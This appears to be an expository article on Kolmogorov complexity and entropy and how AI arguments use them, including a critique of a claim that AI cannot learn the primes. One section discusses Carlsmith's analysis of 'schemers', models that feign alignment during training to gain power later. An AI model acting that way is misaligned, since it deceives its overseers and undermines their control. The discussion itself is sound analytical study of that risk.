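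Strings with high sophistication exist, but simple random sources almost never produce them. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that a sample from P has a randomness deficiency above c with probability at most 2^(−c), so P is usually a good model of its own output. The sophistication of a sample therefore rarely exceeds K(P) by much more than a logarithmic term. No one can prove that a particular string has high sophistication, because high sophistication implies high complexity, and Gregory Chaitin showed that any given formal system can prove lower bounds on complexity only up to some constant. Finzi and colleagues put this constant at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases.

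Sophistication also does not account for computing time. The possible million-bit outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed form a set with a short description, so each output counts as a simple pattern plus at most 256 bits of noise.

Adding a time limit to the original definition of sophistication does not work. Under that definition, the sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program that halts on every input and produces x from some input, where the program and input have a combined length within c of K(x). The halting requirement excludes a universal interpreter, which could otherwise serve as the "model" for every string and leave all the information to the input. But if Kᵗ(x) replaces K(x), an interpreter with a built-in timeout meets the requirement and can still run the shortest fast program for x. Finzi and colleagues conclude that every string would then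 have a sophistication below the same constant, provided that c is large enough to cover the interpreter.

Epiplexity avoids this collapse by measuring the structure of a source instead of a single string. The model has to assign probabilities to all possible outcomes within the time limit, without relying on an input chosen separately for each outcome. Fair coin tosses and the output of a secure generator with a random seed then both have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

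Finzi and colleagues also estimated both quantities for web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters trained on about 5 billion tokens. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in every case. Text had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, although they had the most total information. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. These figures depend on the networks and training methods, as the experiment with cellular automata showed. High epiplexity also does not guarantee that the learned structure is useful for any particular task.

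Much less is proved about how large epiplexity can be. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then the epiplexity of some sources of n-bit strings grows at least as fast as log n. The proof is a counting argument, so it does not identify any such source.

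## How arguments about AI use the theorem

Writers on AI use "simple" in three senses. Data x can be simple because a short program prints it, so K(x) is low. A source or hypothesis P can be simple because a short program computes its probabilities, so K(P) is low. People also sometimes call an outcome simple only because it is likely, so its surprisal is low. When K(P) is small, the theorem links K(x) to surprisal on average.

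The forum post *Simplicity Priors are Tautological* equates simplicity with probability by defining the information content of a hypothesis h as the logarithm of 1/P(h). It concludes that every non-uniform prior favours simple hypotheses, which is true by definition. According to a reply, a hypothesis with a very high Kolmogorov complexity needs only one bit if its probability is one half and the code can point to a stored list of hypotheses. The complexity is then in the list. Since K(h) ≤ log 1/P(h) + K(P) + O(1), a likely hypothesis can be complex only if the prior is complex too.

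### Training loss

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and training adjusts the model to lower its average surprisal on the training text. If the data come from P and the model's distribution is Q, the expected loss is

Σ P(x) log 1/Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where D(P‖Q) is the relative entropy of P with respect to Q, also called the KL divergence. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains this loss as the average length of a code designed for Q when the data come from P. It is lowest when Q equals P.

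Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI*, state the theorem and conclude that systems which minimise KL divergence "are implicitly applying Occam's razor". They repeat this conclusion in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024). The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem relates H(P) to the average of K(x), and both depend only on the data source P. Training changes the model's distribution Q, and the loss contains no penalty for K(Q).

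Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 records of 1,000 fair coin tosses each. The true distribution has a loss of 1,000 bits per record. A model that memorises the records and gives each a probability of 1/1,000 has a training loss of about 10 bits per record. But its program has to contain the records, which takes about 991,000 bits, and its loss on a new record is almost certainly infinite. Adding program length to the total training loss reverses the ranking, with about 1,001,400 bits for the memorising model and 1,000,000 for the true distribution, leaving out constants. Unlike the ordinary training loss, the definition of epiplexity includes a term for program length.

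Training may still favour simple models because of the network's architecture, its random starting weights or the optimisation method. Finding out whether it does requires experiments, because the answer cannot be derived from the formula for the loss.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) concludes that self-improvement is not near unless AI systems can also build symbolic models. (Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs.) The form of the loss does not settle this either. The loss is lowest at P, so if P is computable, a network that reached this minimum would predict as well as the shortest program for P. Whether a network gets close depends on its design, its data and its training.

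Other recent papers use the theorem, or the bound behind it, to measure the complexity of text. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a language model's total surprisal on a text as an upper bound on the text's complexity. This bound holds for single strings, without averaging, but in general it includes an extra term, K(Q), the complexity of the model. The paper avoids that term by choosing a reference machine with the model built in, which works for comparing descriptions under the same model. On an ordinary reference machine, the term could be billions of bits.

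*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes Shannon entropy as an approximation of the average complexity per token. Entropy calculated from token frequencies alone is only an upper bound on this complexity, apart from the bits needed to describe the frequencies, because it does not depend on the order of the tokens. A text that alternates between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit per token by this measure, but a very short program can print it. The paper does use the entropy as an upper bound in its calculations.

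*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) relies more directly on the theorem. Shannon's measures need a distribution, but a researcher usually has one dataset x and one trained model θ. The paper therefore bases its definition of memorization on K(x) − K(x | θ), the number of bits that the model saves in describing the data. It cites Grünwald and Vitányi to argue that this is close to a definition based on entropy. Averaged over possible datasets and models, the two definitions agree up to a term that depends on the complexity of the joint distribution of datasets and models, though nobody knows how large that term is for text from the web.

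### The primes

Kolpakov and Rocke use the theorem mainly to argue that machine learning cannot discover a formula for the primes. They first published the argument in 2023 and revised it in December 2024. They write the primes up to N as a string of N bits, with a 1 at each prime position, and treat the string as the outcome of N independent random variables. They use a theorem of Chebyshev to put the average information in one prime at about ln N, the natural logarithm of N. Since there are about N/ln N primes up to N, the total entropy is about N. By the theorem linking entropy to expected Kolmogorov complexity, the expected complexity is also about N. Kolpakov and Rocke infer that no model can reliably predict the next prime from the earlier ones, and that every model's true positive rate (the share of primes it identifies) approaches zero as N grows.

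But the string is highly compressible. A short fixed program can print it from a description of N by running a sieve, which crosses out the multiples of each prime in turn. For N equal to a million, that description takes about 30 bits. The theorem gives the same answer if P is the distribution that actually produces the primes. This distribution assigns probability 1 to a single string, so its entropy is 0, and K(P) is only of the order of log N.

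Even if the positions were independent, the entropy would be well below N. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and independent bits with that density of 1s have an entropy of about 0.40 bits each, or about 397,000 bits in total. The entropy per integer tends to zero as the primes thin out. Kolpakov and Rocke's total is too high because it counts each prime as a separate draw from the whole range. Listing 78,498 such draws takes about 1.56 million bits, but about 1.16 million of those only record the order of the list, which isn't part of the string of 0s and 1s.

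The sieve program is far shorter than 397,000 bits. This is also evidence that the draws were not independent, because independent draws almost never produce a string whose complexity is so far below its surprisal.

In the follow-up paper, Kolpakov and Rocke acknowledge that a Turing machine can list the primes and that independence does not fully hold. They then bound the complexity of the primes up to 2^N by about N − log N bits, and say their result still holds because N − log N is close to N. But the string for these primes has 2^N bits. For N = 24, their bound is about 20 bits plus a constant, and the string has 16,777,216 bits.

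They also trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, to recognise primes from their binary digits. They report that the true positive rate was low and fell as the integers grew longer, and Kakkar (2026), in *Neural Prime Sieves*, gives it as 2.2 percent for 24-bit integers. That figure is the share of all tested integers that were primes and that the model labelled as prime. Dividing by the number of primes gives a different picture:

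| | 18-bit integers | 24-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| Primes among all integers tested | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Primes that the model labelled as prime | 33.7% | 34.8% |
| Composites that the model labelled as prime | 30.0% | 32.1% |

The model found about a third of the primes, but it was hardly better than chance, since it mislabelled nearly as large a share of the composites. When it labelled a 24-bit integer as prime, it was right 6.9 percent of the time. A rule that labels every odd number as prime would be right nearly 13 percent of the time and miss only the number 2. The experiment is therefore little evidence of what better models could do.

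A short program for the primes does not guarantee that a learner will find it, as the example of pseudorandom generators showed. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that learning is impossible. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (2025) calls small transformers "one-sided oracles" because success shows that the input contains enough information, while failure may be due to too little data or too small a model. The paper also distinguishes predicting an arithmetic function from computing it. Networks trained to recognise squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1, seem to have learned to check only for divisibility by the squares of small primes.

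Later researchers have often accepted the argument and looked for exceptions. Kakkar accepts it for raw integers but not for families of known primes, such as twin primes (pairs that differ by 2), because remainders after division by small numbers constrain which primes belong. Kakkar trained a network on 200,000 primes between 10^7 and 10^9, using these remainders and the gap to the previous prime. The network identified 81 percent of isolated primes (those without a twin) near 5 × 10^8 and 98 percent at 10^16, but the share of twin primes it identified fell from 94 to 53 percent. Kakkar's reason for the exception also applies to primality, because primality, like membership in these families, is computable and depends on remainders.

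Breccia, Gerace and colleagues also cite the argument in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025). They replaced each integer with a code for the shape of its prime factorization, so that all primes share one code, and trained a transformer on the codes for the first 10^11 integers. The transformer predicted about 40 percent of the codes correctly, well above a simpler statistical model, and was about as accurate near 10^15. A short program can generate the entire sequence, so perfect prediction is possible in principle.

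The forum post *Revisiting the Manifold Hypothesis*, which announced a prize for models that predict primes, extends the argument to AI in general, claiming that machine learning alone is "not a complete path to human-level intelligence". A commenter objected that a person who had seen only numbers labelled "prime" or "composite" would do badly too, and that a model given the definition of a prime could do well. A defender of the challenge replied that with the sieve "things get easy". But Kolmogorov complexity allows any program, including the sieve, so an argument based on it cannot rule the sieve out.

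The organisers also planned to test models on ten rearrangements of the prime string, because rearranging a string does not change its Shannon entropy. However, a typical rearrangement lacks the pattern that a sieve exploits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is higher than the original string's, at about 397,000 bits for a million integers.

Kolpakov and Rocke use the theorem more soundly in *Multiplicative Turing Ensembles, Pareto's Law, and Creativity* (2025). They study integers built by multiplying randomly drawn primes, so there is an actual distribution to average over. The average length of a standard code for integers exceeds the entropy of this distribution by a KL divergence. If each integer's probability is at most a constant times the probability implied by the code, that divergence is bounded and, by the theorem, the average code length equals the average complexity up to a constant.

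### Counting every program

Nate Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, proposes a different measure of simplicity for functions, such as sorting a list. Many programs compute the same function, and Soares counts all of them instead of only the shortest:

A(f) = log 1 / (Σ 2^(−length of p))

where the sum runs over all programs p that compute f. A(f) is the surprisal of f when someone picks a program at random, so Soares's measure treats simplicity as high probability, but under a distribution that a programming language fixes.

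Soares's main example is physics. A program that simulates the universe has to specify an origin and a set of axes, which makes it longer, but every choice works equally well. If k extra bits encode an arbitrary choice, there are 2^k programs, each k bits longer, and their combined weight equals that of one program without the extra bits. Soares thinks the laws of physics contain many such choices and so look simpler when all these programs are counted. Solomonoff induction also adds up the weights of programs. If one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1, the total weights are 2/32 and 3/32, so it gives 1 the higher probability.

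Commenters replied that algorithmic information theorists already knew this, and that the two measures differ by at most a constant. For strings, this is the coding theorem. Soares accepted the correction but noted that a constant of 10 bits would still let the probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,000. If the constant is well over 100 bits, as Vitányi's estimate suggests, the factor could be far larger.

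The commenters were probably wrong about functions. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang (2025) points out that the proof of the coding theorem relies on an algorithm that can tell when two programs print the same string. For functions, the algorithm would have to tell when two programs agree on every possible input, which no algorithm can do in general. Lang concludes that the result likely fails for functions unless someone finds a different proof. This problem does not arise for functions with a fixed, finite set of inputs, because their table of outputs is a string and an algorithm can check every entry.

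Lang finds a similar difference between two priors over hypotheses. Changing the reference machine can change a hypothesis's weight by more than any constant factor under the prior that counts all programs, but by at most a constant factor under the usual prior based on K. Both priors assign the same probabilities to sequences of observations, up to a constant factor, so the choice between them matters more for claims about which hypothesis is simple than for prediction.

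### Simplicity and scheming

Some arguments about AI risk concern the complexity of the trained model itself. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training is likely to produce a schemer, a model that pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later. One argument for expecting a schemer, which Carlsmith takes mainly from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is that training favours simple models. Many goals could motivate scheming, so training can select the simplest of them, whereas a model that sincerely does what its developers want needs one particular goal, which may be complex.

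Carlsmith asks what "simple" means here. It could mean the length of a program that reproduces the model's algorithm, or the number of parameters the network uses for it. If it only means "likely under the prior", the argument is circular.

Carlsmith also estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. Schemers and other models both need to represent concepts such as honesty, so the only saving is in pointing to a different concept as the goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals but that the advantage may be very small.

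Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training selects models. Fifty bits is a negligible share of the network's capacity, but if training chose each model with probability proportional to 2^(−complexity), a 50-bit difference would make the simpler model about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. If simplicity means program length, changing the programming language could also shift the comparison by more than 50 bits.

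The theorem plays no part in this argument, since it concerns average data and not a particular trained model. The closest connection is the "Levin bound", which Carlsmith discusses in a footnote. It says that the probability of random weights implementing a function f is at most 2^(−K(f) + O(1)). Carlsmith suspects that this is nearly vacuous, because a similar bound holds for any distribution over weights. It is the single-string bound from the proof of the theorem, applied to functions with a finite set of inputs:

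P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(P) + O(1))

Here P is the distribution over functions that random weights produce. The bound holds for every computable P, but it is informative only when K(P) is small. If a few thousand bits can describe the architecture and how the starting weights are drawn, then a function with a complexity of a million bits is extremely unlikely. But the bound cannot rank two functions whose complexities differ by 50 bits, because K(P) and the constant are probably larger than that. It also does not imply that simple functions are likely, and it applies only to the network before training. Carlsmith gives more weight to experiments in which randomly initialised networks favoured functions that compress well.

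### Shared information in individual strings

Research on natural latents asks when two observers who compress the same data will arrive at the same concepts. The theory began with random variables and Shannon entropy, and a version for individual strings now exists. Suppose ten strings all start with the same 1,000 random bits and each continues with 1,000 random bits of its own. The shared beginning is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, up to a small allowance:

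- Together with one extra string for each observation, it gives a shortest description of all the observations jointly.
- Together with the extra string for any single observation, it gives a shortest description of that observation.

A summary that left out half of the shared bits would fail the joint condition, because the description of every extra string would have to repeat the missing bits. A summary would fail the individual condition if it included the first string's private bits, because those bits don't help describe the other strings.

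If one string meets the joint condition and another meets the individual condition, a short program can compute the second from the first. The program's length is on the order of the allowances plus the logarithm of the data's complexity. So if two observers each find a string that meets both conditions, they can use short programs to compute each string from the other. A given dataset may have no string that meets both conditions.

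This result does not follow from the theorem about expected complexity, because that theorem averages over a known distribution and the strings here need not come from one. The Shannon version uses diagrams to show which variables are independent given others. For strings, each diagram becomes an inequality between description lengths. The rules for changing one diagram into another need new proofs, because some identities that are exact for entropy hold for Kolmogorov complexity only up to logarithmic terms.
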